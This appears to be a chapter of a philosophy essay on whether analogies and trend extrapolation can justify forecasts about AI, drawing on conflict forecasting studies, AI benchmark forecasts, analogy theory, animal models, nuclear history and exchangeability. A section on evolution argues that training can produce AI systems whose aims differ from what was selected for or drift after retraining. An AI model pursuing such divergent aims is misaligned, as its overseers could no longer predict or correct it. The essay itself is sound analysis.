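The most direct test of analogies comes from research on human conflicts. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) studied a procedure in which experts list past situations similar to the current one, rate how similar they are, and match the outcome of each to one of the outcomes now possible. An administrator then uses a fixed rule to turn these matches into a forecast, so the experts can't pick the analogy that suits them. Someone predicting how a strike will end, for instance, would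 have to list several earlier strikes before seeing which outcome the list supported.

Green and Armstrong compared structured analogies with unaided judgment on eight conflicts. Experts who just gave their opinion were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Those who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time, rising to 60% among those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts work together didn't improve accuracy.

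The low score for unaided experts matches an earlier finding by Green and Armstrong (2004). Their paper, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices on eight real conflicts and found the experts little more accurate. A related study at Victoria University of Wellington, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that game theorists were right about a third of the time. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 45% of the time, and those from simulated interactions, in which people play the parties to the conflict, were right 62% of the time.

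These results are evidence against the view that analogies are useless for prediction. They also support a criticism of how people usually use analogies, because the gain came from a procedure that makes it harder to choose one convenient case. But the 60% figure is hard to interpret because those experts were not randomly assigned to have relevant experience. They may have known more about the conflict in general, or the conflicts they recognized may have been easier to predict.

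The sample is also smaller than it looks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracy rates p₁ and p₂, using the usual 5% standard of significance, we need about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent forecasts by each method. For 46% and 32%, n is about 190. Even several hundred forecasts wouldn't be fully independent if they concerned the same eight conflicts, because one surprising outcome would make many experts wrong together.

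We could count conflicts instead. If the procedure made no difference, and was equally likely to do better or worse on each conflict, it would still do better on at least six of the eight about 14% of the time, and on at least seven about 3.5% of the time. So eight conflicts can provide real evidence only if the results are very consistent, and that evidence is about conflicts between people. No one has run a comparable experiment on whether electricity predicts how later technologies spread. Even a generous list of general-purpose technologies would contain only a few dozen, far short of 190.

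### Scoring old forecasts of technology

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. It included pocket telephones and business computers, but also human hibernation, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). The panel judged fewer than half of all the forecasts to be both good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications.

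Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in computing, where components kept getting cheaper and more powerful. This explanation supports extrapolation, at least where a trend has lasted. Most of the technology forecasts failed but most of the computing forecasts succeeded, so whether AI has a bad record depends on which reference class it is put in. Both results come from one list by two authors, so neither should be given much weight.

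More recent evidence, about AI itself, comes from *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), in which the Forecasting Research Institute scored part of its 2022 tournament. Participants had forecast how well AI would do by mid-2025 on MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge; and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. They had also forecast when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasting on other questions.

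| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the people with the better general record did worse on every question. If the four outcomes had nothing to do with each other, the superforecasters' figures would imply that the chance of all four was

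0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 32,000. But rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them, so a forecaster who missed that improvement would get all four wrong at once. Without assuming independence, we can say only that the chance of all four was at most 2.3%, the figure for the least likely one. That is still a poor result. But it may amount to little more than a single mistake, which many people made four times.

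Forecasters who extrapolate trends have made similar errors. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of AI's "time horizon" on software tasks, meaning how long a person needs for tasks that AI completes half the time. The horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecast was raised to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with an 80th percentile of 40. But Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after its predecessor, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

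That estimate is rough, because the test has few very long tasks and their human completion times are often guesses. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, puts the newer growth rate at about tenfold a year, which means doubling about every 3.6 months (12 × log 2 / log 10).

### The break in the pretraining trend

In November 2026 another trend turned out to have broken. During pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Researchers measure how well it does on N pieces of text it hasn't seen by its loss,

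L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. The perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), explains that he published the company's log-perplexity figures to help developers agree on shared safety standards. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1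 times as fast. Extending the old line for nine months past the break would have predicted a fall of about 0.017, whereas the new line gives about 0.117.

How bad this is for extrapolation depends on why it happened. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the slow period was unusual and the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, so there is no particular reason to expect the steep trend to continue. The data fit this fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A forecaster who knew about OpenAI's difficulties might have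 expected a jump once the company solved them, but probably couldn't have predicted its date or size.

Part of the break may also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but adds that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. It is also unclear whether the figures allow for OpenAI's switch, with GPT-4o in 2024, to a different way of dividing text into pieces. The switch came too early to explain a break in 2026, but if the new pieces were longer and so harder to predict, it could have made the earlier progress look slower than it was.

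The analysis fits two connected lines to only 13 models, which is little data for estimating four numbers: a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break. The steeper line also covers less than a year at one company.

Two broader indices of AI capability don't show the same break and continued on trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). As a possible explanation, METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output. Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), who adds Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes,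 Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. So even with a correct forecast of the loss, we wouldn't have known what the models could do.

An earlier acceleration was just as uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several metrics around when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But on an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks, a single unbroken trend fitted the data best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.

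### What the errors count against

These results are not good evidence against analogies between AI and older technologies, because none tested such analogies. The conflict experiments suggest that analogies help when people collect several and commit to a rule for using them. Most people who cite electricity or nuclear weapons in the AI dispute do neither, and a skeptic could fairly object to that. The same objection would apply to careless analogies about strikes and wars, but we can accept that without giving up induction.

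The case against extrapolation is better, though it is easy to exaggerate. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal production and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. But trends also seem to explain why the 1967 forecasts about computing did so well, and OpenAI's old trend line held for more than three years before it failed. This mixed record is a reason to give wider ranges, to look for causes that might change the trend, and to distrust an extrapolation more the further it goes. That last point counts heavily against confident dates for superintelligence but hardly at all against a forecast for next month.

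Fisher and Severini also describe a defense of extrapolation that makes extrapolation harder to test. The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that each technology eventually levels off but a new one takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. A forecaster who says this can explain any slowdown as the end of one technology and any jump as the start of the next. Unless the forecaster says in advance what would count as a failure, the theory can't build up a record of successes or failures.

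The evidence doesn't justify rejecting all AI forecasts. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament did badly on four closely related questions about the next three years. That doesn't show that people can't forecast how fast companies will adopt AI or how many chips they will buy. It also doesn't justify giving up on forecasting and assuming that things will go on as before, because that assumption is itself a forecast, and on those four questions it would have been worse than the experts' estimates.

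Narayanan and Kapoor can cite this record to support their view that estimates of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Citing it wouldn't commit them to doubting bridges and bread, as a demand for proof would. But the scored questions were about test results, so they are only indirect evidence about extinction estimates. They also don't support the idea that forecasters exaggerate what AI will be able to do, since both groups underestimated the results on all four questions.

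## Relevant differences and the problem of knowing which they are

Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so a skeptic can't show that forecasts about it have a bad record. The skeptic can still object to a precedent by pointing to a difference between it and AI that we know affects the outcome. Novelty alone isn't enough, because tomorrow is also new and we still make predictions about it. This suggests another stopping rule besides evidence of error, which is that a difference defeats an analogy only if it bears on the link between the features the two cases share and the feature being predicted.

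*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example where people might know the link exactly. Suppose that what a buyer will pay for a used car, Q, depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, color and accident history. Then

Q = F(P₁, P₂, …, P₆),

where the Ps are those six features. If two cars agree on all six, the buyer will pay the same for both. One may have belonged to a dentist and the other to a plumber, but the owner's job isn't in the formula, so that difference doesn't matter.

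Nobody has a formula like that for AI, so anyone who applies the rule has to work out which differences matter.

### Hesse, Bartha and the flow of heat

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse set out an analogy as a table with two columns, one for the familiar system and one for the system we want to know about. Similarities run across the table, and causal relations run down each column. She had three requirements for a good analogy. The systems must be alike in some observable ways. In the familiar system, the shared features must be causally connected to the predicted one. And the other system must not have been shown to lack the essential properties and causal relations of the familiar one.

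Her last requirement explains what went wrong with a famous analogy. In the early nineteenth century, many physicists thought of heat as a fluid. Water flows through a pipe from high pressure to low, and heat flows along a metal bar from hot to cold. The equations have the same form too:

pressure difference = k × flow of water

temperature difference = R × flow of heat,

where k and R are constants for a given pipe and bar. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot compared a steam engine to a water mill. All the water that enters a mill leaves it at the bottom, and Carnot assumed that all the heat that enters an engine leaves it too. James Joule's experiments in the 1840s helped to show that this was wrong. Heat and work can turn into each other, so an engine uses up some of the heat it takes in. Hesse concluded that the analogy had become unacceptable, because the theory of fluids depends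 so heavily on the fluid being conserved.

Her verdict is too sweeping, because the difference matters to only some conclusions. In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) describes a test that applies to one inference at a time. It begins with what he calls a prior association, a clear connection in the familiar system between the shared features and the predicted one. The features essential to this connection are the critical factors. The analogy passes if we know that the other system has at least one of them and don't know that it lacks any. If we know that it lacks one, Bartha calls this a critical disanalogy.

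Carnot's conclusion about engines fails this test today because it depends on water being conserved as it turns the wheel, and heat isn't conserved when it drives an engine. But we can infer from water pipes that doubling the length of a bar will halve the flow of heat through it. That conclusion depends on heat being conserved only while it travels along the bar, where none of it turns into work. Joule's discovery therefore doesn't undermine it, and engineers still use the equation.

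Some relevant differences strengthen an analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is now, which made it less like Antarctica. But cold is an obstacle to life, so the Antarctic microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars than on Mars today.

Awkwardly, ignorance makes Bartha's test easier to pass. Carnot's inference would have passed in 1824, when few physicists doubted that heat was conserved. The philosopher John Norton similarly notes in *The Material Theory of Induction* that the usual warnings against weak analogies would hardly have helped an early nineteenth-century physicist, because the analogy looked strong until people discovered more about heat. Bartha can accept this, since he claims only that a conclusion which passes is plausible enough to investigate. This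 claim is modest, and should be especially so for superintelligence, because we know so little about it that analogies to chimpanzees and to golden retrievers might both pass.

### From rats to people

Medical researchers have the same problem whenever they test a drug on rats, which differ from people in countless ways. LaFollette and Shanks (1996), in *Causal Disanalogy I*, put the burden of proof on the researcher. They argue that we can be confident about inferring from animals to humans only if there are no causally relevant differences between them, and that researchers can't just assume this. If D is the claim that there is a relevant difference, and K means "we know that", Bartha's test requires

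¬K(D),

while LaFollette and Shanks ask for

K(¬D).

A researcher who has no idea whether there is a relevant difference meets Bartha's condition but not theirs.

They have a positive reason for suspicion because evolution often gives species different ways of doing the same job. People excrete waste nitrogen as urea dissolved in a good deal of water. That much water would weigh a bird down in flight, so birds excrete nearly solid uric acid instead. Organs also depend on one another, so a change in one tends to bring changes elsewhere. Even gut bacteria, which can alter a drug before it reaches the blood, vary between species.

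LaFollette and Shanks accept that some results carry over from rats to humans. If concentrated sulfuric acid destroys a rat's tissue, it will destroy ours too. We expect this because we know what the acid does to organic compounds in general, and we need to know very little about rats. But the effects of breathing tiny amounts of acid for years depend on details of the body that may differ between rats and people. LaFollette and Shanks say we would need extensive tests on humans to be confident that there were no relevant differences, and the animal tests were supposed to make human tests unnecessary.

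Research on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows that apparent similarities can hide relevant differences. *Lost in Translation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes research published in 2013 that found fundamentally different mechanisms behind the seemingly similar responses of mice and people to burns and acute infections. Among genes whose activity changed significantly in people, the changes in the corresponding mouse genes were "close to random". By then, drugs developed in mice to block the immune response to sepsis had failed to help patients in 150 clinical trials.

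Other inferences from mice have succeeded. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain like morphine, and tests on several other species and eventually on people confirmed this. He didn't know all the factors that might have mattered, but his guess was good enough to justify the next test, which is all that meeting Bartha's standard is supposed to show.

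The stricter standard also faces a companions-in-guilt argument. LaFollette and Shanks admit that genes, development and environment may prevent a perfect causal match even between two humans. If every relevant difference blocked an inference, doctors could learn nothing about their patients from a trial on volunteers. LaFollette and Shanks conclude that animal research is of uncertain value for predicting effects on humans, not that it is worthless, and the sepsis trials support that conclusion.

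### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the underlying difficulty the extrapolator's circle. It seems we can't know that rats are a good model for a chemical's effects on people unless we already know those effects, in which case we don't need the rats. *Models and mechanisms* divides the problem in two. A theory of extrapolation has to explain how an inference can be justified when the animal and the human differ in relevant ways, and how researchers can recognize a suitable animal when they have only limited information about humans.

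Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out, stage by stage, how the chemical produces its effect in the animal. They then use what they know about the two species to pick out the stages where an important difference is likely, and compare the species only at those stages.

One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison made by molds that grow on peanuts and corn. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice, so researchers had to decide which species was the better guide to humans. The liver turns aflatoxin into a compound that damages DNA. Mice have an enzyme that neutralizes this compound efficiently, and rats are much worse at it. Researchers could study this step in samples of human liver without exposing anyone to the poison, and they found that people are more like rats.

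This breaks the circle because comparing one stage takes much less knowledge than understanding the whole process in humans. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* supports the approach with the history of statins, which lower cholesterol. The paper compares process tracing with three other strategies, including generalizing from the species already tested and relying on how closely species are related, and concludes that extrapolations are more reliable the more directly they establish that the mechanisms are similar.

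The method still depends on choosing the right stages. If mice and people differ at a stage that nobody thought to check, the comparison will miss the difference. Researchers choose stages based on their experience of where species tend to differ, and that experience may not cover the new case.

Trott suggests in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that many problems in research on large language models are also questions about the limits of extrapolation. Researchers can often check whether a finding about one model holds for another by testing the other model, but no one can test a superintelligence. The closest thing to Steel's method is to compare the precedent with the parts of the process that people can already examine, such as how developers train AI today.

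### Evolution and the training of AI

Quintin Pope makes a comparison of this kind when he objects to evolution as a precedent for AI. The usual warning treats our ancestors' environment as the training and modern life, with its contraception, as the deployment. Pope replies that people keep learning all their lives, from rewards and from errors in their brains' predictions, rather than being trained once and then deployed. A prehistoric hunter and a modern office worker are therefore more like systems from two separate training runs on different data than like one trained system in two places.

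If Pope is right, evolution is no evidence that an AI whose training has finished will behave differently in new conditions. Evidence for that would have to come from a case in which one trained system moves from one environment to another, and on his account humans aren't such a case.

But the objection doesn't affect the more basic claim that a process can select strongly for one result and produce minds that want something else. Even before the environment changed, prehistoric people wanted food, sex and the respect of their neighbors. None of them wanted to spread their genes, because they didn't know genes existed. Pope's description also supports a different warning. If similar brains acquire different aims from different experience, developers who retrain a well-behaved AI on new data can't assume its aims will stay the same.

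A defender of the original warning could also argue that evolution trained the genome. Children like sugar partly because of genes that spread when sugar was scarce, and those genes don't change in response to a child's modern diet. On this view, modern life is a kind of deployment after all. Whether Pope has found a critical difference depends on whether an AI's parameters are more like a genome or more like a brain. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's point about how directly training adjusts a network favors the brain. It also makes evolution weaker evidence that AI training will go wrong, because developers can correct what a system has learned and natural selection can't. But it doesn't rule out the possibility, since a single case is enough to show that something can happen.

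### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear precedent is harder to assess as a whole because people draw so many conclusions from it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and lists the differences that critics most often raise. Hatz doesn't match each difference to the conclusions it affects, but the reviewed works contain most of the information needed to do so.

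| Difference | Conclusion it defeats | Conclusion it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| AI is software, while bombs need uranium or plutonium | Inspectors can keep track of AI as they keep track of uranium | Secrets leak even from closely guarded projects |
| AI is developing faster | There is time to build international institutions at the pace of the nuclear age | Rivals are readier to accept limits when both feel vulnerable |
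| Private companies lead the work, while states controlled early nuclear research | A government can control the technology by controlling its own program | Governments can require private operators to show that their systems are safe |
| Compliance is harder to verify | Treaties can limit AI systems as they limited missiles | Governments may be able to verify physical inputs, such as chips |
| People don't agree about the danger, as they largely did after Hiroshima | Governments will soon treat AI as a common threat | A sudden shock can briefly make radical proposals respectable |
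| AI has uses across the whole economy | Competition over AI as a whole is an arms race | Military uses of AI could start one |

The conclusion about secrets comes from Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies got through its security, and Ord infers that AI developers shouldn't delay safety work in the hope that secrecy will keep their rivals far behind. Software is probably easier to steal than a bomb factory is to copy, and this difference strengthens his conclusion, just as the warmer climate of ancient Mars strengthened the case for life there.

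The comparison between chips and uranium is weaker. Mauricio Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty may be no harder than verifying some nuclear ones if inspectors concentrate on hardware. Sastry and co-authors, who also favor controlling chips, point out that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. They add that anyone can copy a trained model once its parameters become public, which has no close parallel in nuclear weapons. Controlling chips might therefore limit who can train the most advanced models, but it would do much less to limit who can use a model whose parameters are already public.

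None of the six differences directly undermines the lesson that several writers take from the Baruch Plan. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body should control all dangerous nuclear activities. According to Boudreaux and co-authors, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. This prediction depends on how states treat each other, and very little on what the weapons are made of. But the lesson comes from one episode, and an analogy can be weak evidence even if no objection about relevant differences succeeds.

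Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where the differences are large. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes bold proposals easier to discuss, and shows what won't work. A skeptic about precedents can accept the first two uses, because neither predicts anything. The third is less straightforward. Hatz counts it as a lesson of the comparison that a copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, wouldn't work for AI. We learn from history what the agency's inspectors rely on, but we know they couldn't rely on it for AI only from our knowledge of software.

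### Where judgments of relevance come from

We also learn from experience which differences are relevant. We think software is easy to hide because people have hidden it, and we think states resent a rival's monopoly because they have resented such monopolies before. Toxicologists know that a liver enzyme matters because of earlier experiments with enzymes. If someone asks why those past cases are a guide to new ones, we will cite still other cases, just as physicists defending a claim about the early universe will cite laws they tested on parts of the universe.

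Norton thinks all induction works like this and doesn't consider it a problem. The local fact that samples of an element generally have the same physical properties lets us infer from a few samples that all bismuth melts at 271°C. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton argues that Hume's problem arises only for universal rules of induction, and that there are none. In Norton's view, local facts support one another in a dense network. John Worrall and Thomas Kelly objected that the network could never get started, because the first induction would need a general fact that nobody could have learned yet. Norton answers that scientists can adopt the fact as a hypothesis and find support for it later. Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, argues that Norton wavers between saying that facts license inductions and saying that our knowledge of them does, and that neither version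 solves Hume's problem. Bartha objects that scientists often use an analogy before anybody has independent support for the fact it depends on. For example, some nineteenth-century physicists looked for musical ratios in the light from hydrogen because they thought atoms might vibrate like tuning forks.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that every emerald examined so far has been green, but also "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, so we need some further reason to expect emeralds examined after that date to be green, and philosophers still disagree about what that reason is.

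Toxicologists can compare livers despite both puzzles because they already trust many inductions about chemistry and anatomy. People making predictions about superintelligence have much less of this background to draw on. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, which defends Norton's theory, agrees with Kelly that the natural way to challenge it is with cases where people seem to reason well without knowing the local facts. If Norton is right, an analogy with superintelligence is only as good as the facts that connect the two cases, and nobody has been able to check many of those facts.

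The rule about relevant differences therefore limits skepticism only for people who trust the inductions they use to identify relevant differences. Yudkowsky and Soares can use the rule when they object that superintelligence allows no second try. They know this difference is relevant because they have learned from history how engineers make things safe. Someone who says that AI is so different that we can learn nothing about it from history can't use their argument, because it depends on a lesson from history.

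## Weakening an analogy by degrees: a worked probability model

A difference can affect a prediction without making it useless. A man who has baked the same cake for years in a gas oven can roughly predict how long it will take in an electric one. He should check it early, but he has no reason to expect it to take six hours.

This suggests a third stopping rule, besides evidence of error and relevance. A difference between AI and a precedent may lower the precedent's weight by an amount we can estimate, so we don't have to either trust the precedent fully or ignore it. Doubts about AI precedents then needn't spread to inferences about bread and bridges, because the same method can greatly reduce the weight of one inference and barely change that of another. The method comes from probability theory, but using it to answer skeptics about AI precedents is a reconstruction.

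### Exchangeability

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti found a precise way to say that past and future cases are alike. Someone treats observations as exchangeable if she thinks their order carries no information. Suppose she draws balls from an urn and puts each one back, without knowing how many are white. If the draws are exchangeable for her, she gives white, white, black the same probability as black, white, white. In general,

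P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X₁ = x<sub>σ(1)</sub>, …, Xₙ = x<sub>σ(n)</sub>)

for every reordering σ of the results.

As Fortini and Petrone explain in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024), this describes her information, not the urn. The balls don't affect one another, but she learns something about the mixture from each one, and so about the next ball. According to *Uniform rates of the Glivenko-Cantelli convergence* (2017), exchangeability makes precise the idea that observations are analogous but not necessarily identical.

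De Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless series of draws as exchangeable must reason as if there were a fixed but unknown proportion p of white balls. If μ describes how her opinion is spread over the possible values of p, the probability of a particular series of n draws with h white balls is

∫₀¹ p<sup>h</sup>(1 − p)<sup>n−h</sup> dμ(p).

Under mild conditions, her opinion about p concentrates more and more around the frequency she has observed. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) calls this a solution to Hume's problem of why the future should resemble the past, though one that leaves the choice of μ open. De Finetti thought Hume had formulated the question correctly, according to a passage quoted in *Some philosophical reflections on de Finetti's thought*.

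An inductive skeptic can still disagree, because treating tomorrow's loaf as exchangeable with earlier loaves already assumes much of what Hume wanted a reason for. Even that assumption isn't enough, because someone can accept it and still be certain that every loaf has a 50% chance of nourishing her, whatever the others did. After ten thousand nourishing loaves, she will still give the next one 50%, and the theorem doesn't show that she is wrong.

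Huttegger (2016) explains in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* that de Finetti regarded exchangeability as a personal judgment that takes some knowledge of the situation, not as something reason requires of everyone. De Finetti's theorem only connects judgments with rules for learning, so a person who uses a rule while denying the assumptions behind it is inconsistent. This modest result is enough for an argument with the people in the AI dispute, because they all already learn from experience.

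### Partial exchangeability and the weight of an analogy

Cases often seem similar, but not similar enough to be interchangeable. Suppose doctors test a drug on women and men. They might treat the women's results as exchangeable with one another, and likewise the men's, but not treat a woman's result as exchangeable with a man's. De Finetti called this partial exchangeability. It involves two unknown success rates, p for women and θ for men. How much the doctors can learn about men from the women's results depends on how closely they expect the two rates to agree.

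Diaconis (2022), in *Partial Exchangeability for Contingency Tables*, describes de Finetti's suggestion for cases where the difference between the groups hardly matters. Before the trial, the doctors give each pair of rates a probability density proportional to

e<sup>−A(p − θ)²</sup>,

where A is a constant they choose. If A is 0, all pairs are equally likely and the women's results are no evidence about men. If A is 100, the doctors consider a pair of equal rates about 8,100 times as likely as a pair that differ by 0.3, so the women's results are strong evidence about men. Values in between give intermediate weights.

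The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted to derive rules for learning from a few simple principles. In his mature system, the probability that the next case has outcome i is

(nᵢ + αᵢ) / (n + Σα),

where nᵢ of the n cases so far had that outcome and the αs represent opinions held before any observations. If a die has shown 3 sixes in 10 throws and each of the six αs is 1, the probability of a six on the next throw is 4/16, or 25%. The rule has no place for throws of a similar die, which either count in full or don't count. Huttegger (2019), in *Analogical Predictive Probabilities*, notes that Carnap's original system is well known for dealing inadequately with analogy.

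Huttegger's 2016 paper proposes a rule that adds the other type of case at a discount:

(nᵢ₁ + βnᵢ₂ + αᵢ₁) / (N₁ + βN₂ + Σα).

Here N₁ and N₂ count the cases of the type we are predicting and of the other type, nᵢ₁ and nᵢ₂ count those with outcome i, and β is the weight of the analogy. Suppose patients can get better, stay the same or get worse, and each α is 1. In an invented trial, 60 of 100 women and 3 of 10 men got better. If β is 0, the chance that the next man gets better is 4/13, or 31%. If β is 1, it is 64/113, or 57%. If β is 0.1, the 100 women count as much as 10 men, and the chance is 10/23, or 43%.

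Under this rule, the women's results keep affecting the prediction for men, however many men are treated. If the numbers of men and women grow equally, and 60% of women and 30% of men get better in the long run, the doctors will keep predicting about 33% for men. Huttegger defends this for cases with a lasting connection between the types, such as metals that conduct electricity because of chemical properties they share. On de Finetti's approach, the women's results matter less as the men's results accumulate. That seems better for AI, because we should no longer need electric motors to predict how AI will do in the next industry once it has spread through a hundred others.

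### Five technologies and a sixth

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that five past technologies took 40, 30, 20, 25 and 35 years to spread through the economy. Their mean is 30 years and their sample standard deviation is 7.9. If we treat a sixth technology as exchangeable with these and assume that such times follow a normal distribution, our forecast is 30 years. The standard deviation of the forecast has to allow for having estimated the mean from only five cases, so it is

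7.9 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 8.7.

For a sample this small, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 of these standard deviations on each side. So the sixth technology could take anywhere from 6 to 54 years, a range too wide to help a government much with planning.

Now suppose somebody has measured how long one of these technologies took to spread in each of 100 countries, and found a standard deviation of 4 years. The standard deviation of a forecast for the next country is

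4 × √(1 + 1/100) ≈ 4.0,

and the 95% interval is only about 8 years on either side of the mean. A skeptic can therefore say that the history of technology is a vague guide to the next technology and still predict fairly closely how long electricity will take to spread in one more country. She isn't applying a double standard, because she uses the same formula both times. The intervals differ because technologies vary more than countries do in this example, and because there are fewer of them.

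The forecast for the sixth technology ignores the order of the other five. If they had arrived in the order 40, 35, 30, 25, 20, most people would expect the next to take about 15 years, but anyone who treats the times as exchangeable still has to say 30. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about coins in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*. After twenty tosses alternating between heads and tails, he would bet on the pattern continuing, but the same ten heads and ten tails in a jumbled order would give him no reason to favor either side. He concludes that a rational person should divide her confidence among several hypotheses about how a sequence arises, including some on which order matters. Someone who thinks technologies are spreading ever faster should do the same here.

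### The chance that AI doesn't belong

A skeptic will say that AI may not be a sixth member of this population at all. We can include that possibility in the calculation. Let the probability that AI belongs be 0.7, and suppose that if it doesn't, it has a 0.5 chance of spreading within 10 years. If it does belong, the forecast above gives it a chance of only 0.04 of spreading that fast. Overall, the chance is

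0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.18.

Suppose we then notice a disanalogy, for example that AI reaches people through devices they already own. If AI is three times as likely to have this feature as an outsider than as a member, the odds that it belongs fall to a third of what they were:

(0.7 / 0.3) × (1/3) ≈ 0.78.

Odds of 0.78 correspond to a probability of 0.44. The chance that AI spreads within 10 years becomes

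0.44 × 0.04 + 0.56 × 0.5 ≈ 0.30.

The disanalogy has reduced the weight of the precedents, but they still count. It could reduce their weight to zero only if no member of the population could have the feature.

Novelty alone leaves the probability that AI belongs to the population at 0.7. AI is certain to be new in some respect whether or not it belongs, so the factor is 1 instead of 3.

### Where judgment enters

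The choice of technologies for the population is a judgment, and it affects the estimate. Using only the fastest three of the five would raise the chance of a member spreading within 10 years from 0.04 to 0.06, and using only the slowest three would lower it to 0.02. Adding a sixth that took 8 years would raise it to 0.12. The normal distribution is also questionable, because it gives the next technology about a 1% chance of spreading in a negative number of years. Assuming that the logarithms of the times are normally distributed avoids this problem and lowers the chance of spreading within 10 years from 0.04 to 0.01. But none of these changes moves the final figure of 0.30 by more than about 0.04.

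We can partly check the factor of three, which is the chance that an outsider would have the feature divided by the chance that a member would. If one of the five past technologies reached people through devices they already owned, the chance for a member is roughly 0.2. The chance for an outsider can't be more than 1, so the factor can't be much more than five, and a factor of five would raise the final figure only to 0.35. Three independent disanalogies with a factor of three each would raise it to 0.46. But people who list differences between AI and older technologies often count one difference several times. AI is cheap to copy, quick to distribute and easy to update largely because it is software, so multiplying three factors for these would exaggerate their effect.

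The 0.5 matters most. After the disanalogy, 0.28 of the 0.30 comes from the possibility that AI is an outsider, and the five technologies are no evidence about outsiders. The final figure would be 0.07 if we replaced the 0.5 with 0.1, and 0.52 if we replaced it with 0.9. Huttegger's rule has a similar weakness. Suppose we sort spreading times into under 10 years, 10 to 30 and over 30, set each α to 1, and have no cases of AI itself to go on. The chance that AI spreads in under 10 years is 1/8 if the old technologies count in full and about 0.18 if they count half. If they don't count at all, it is one third, which comes entirely from the αs and the decision to use three categories.

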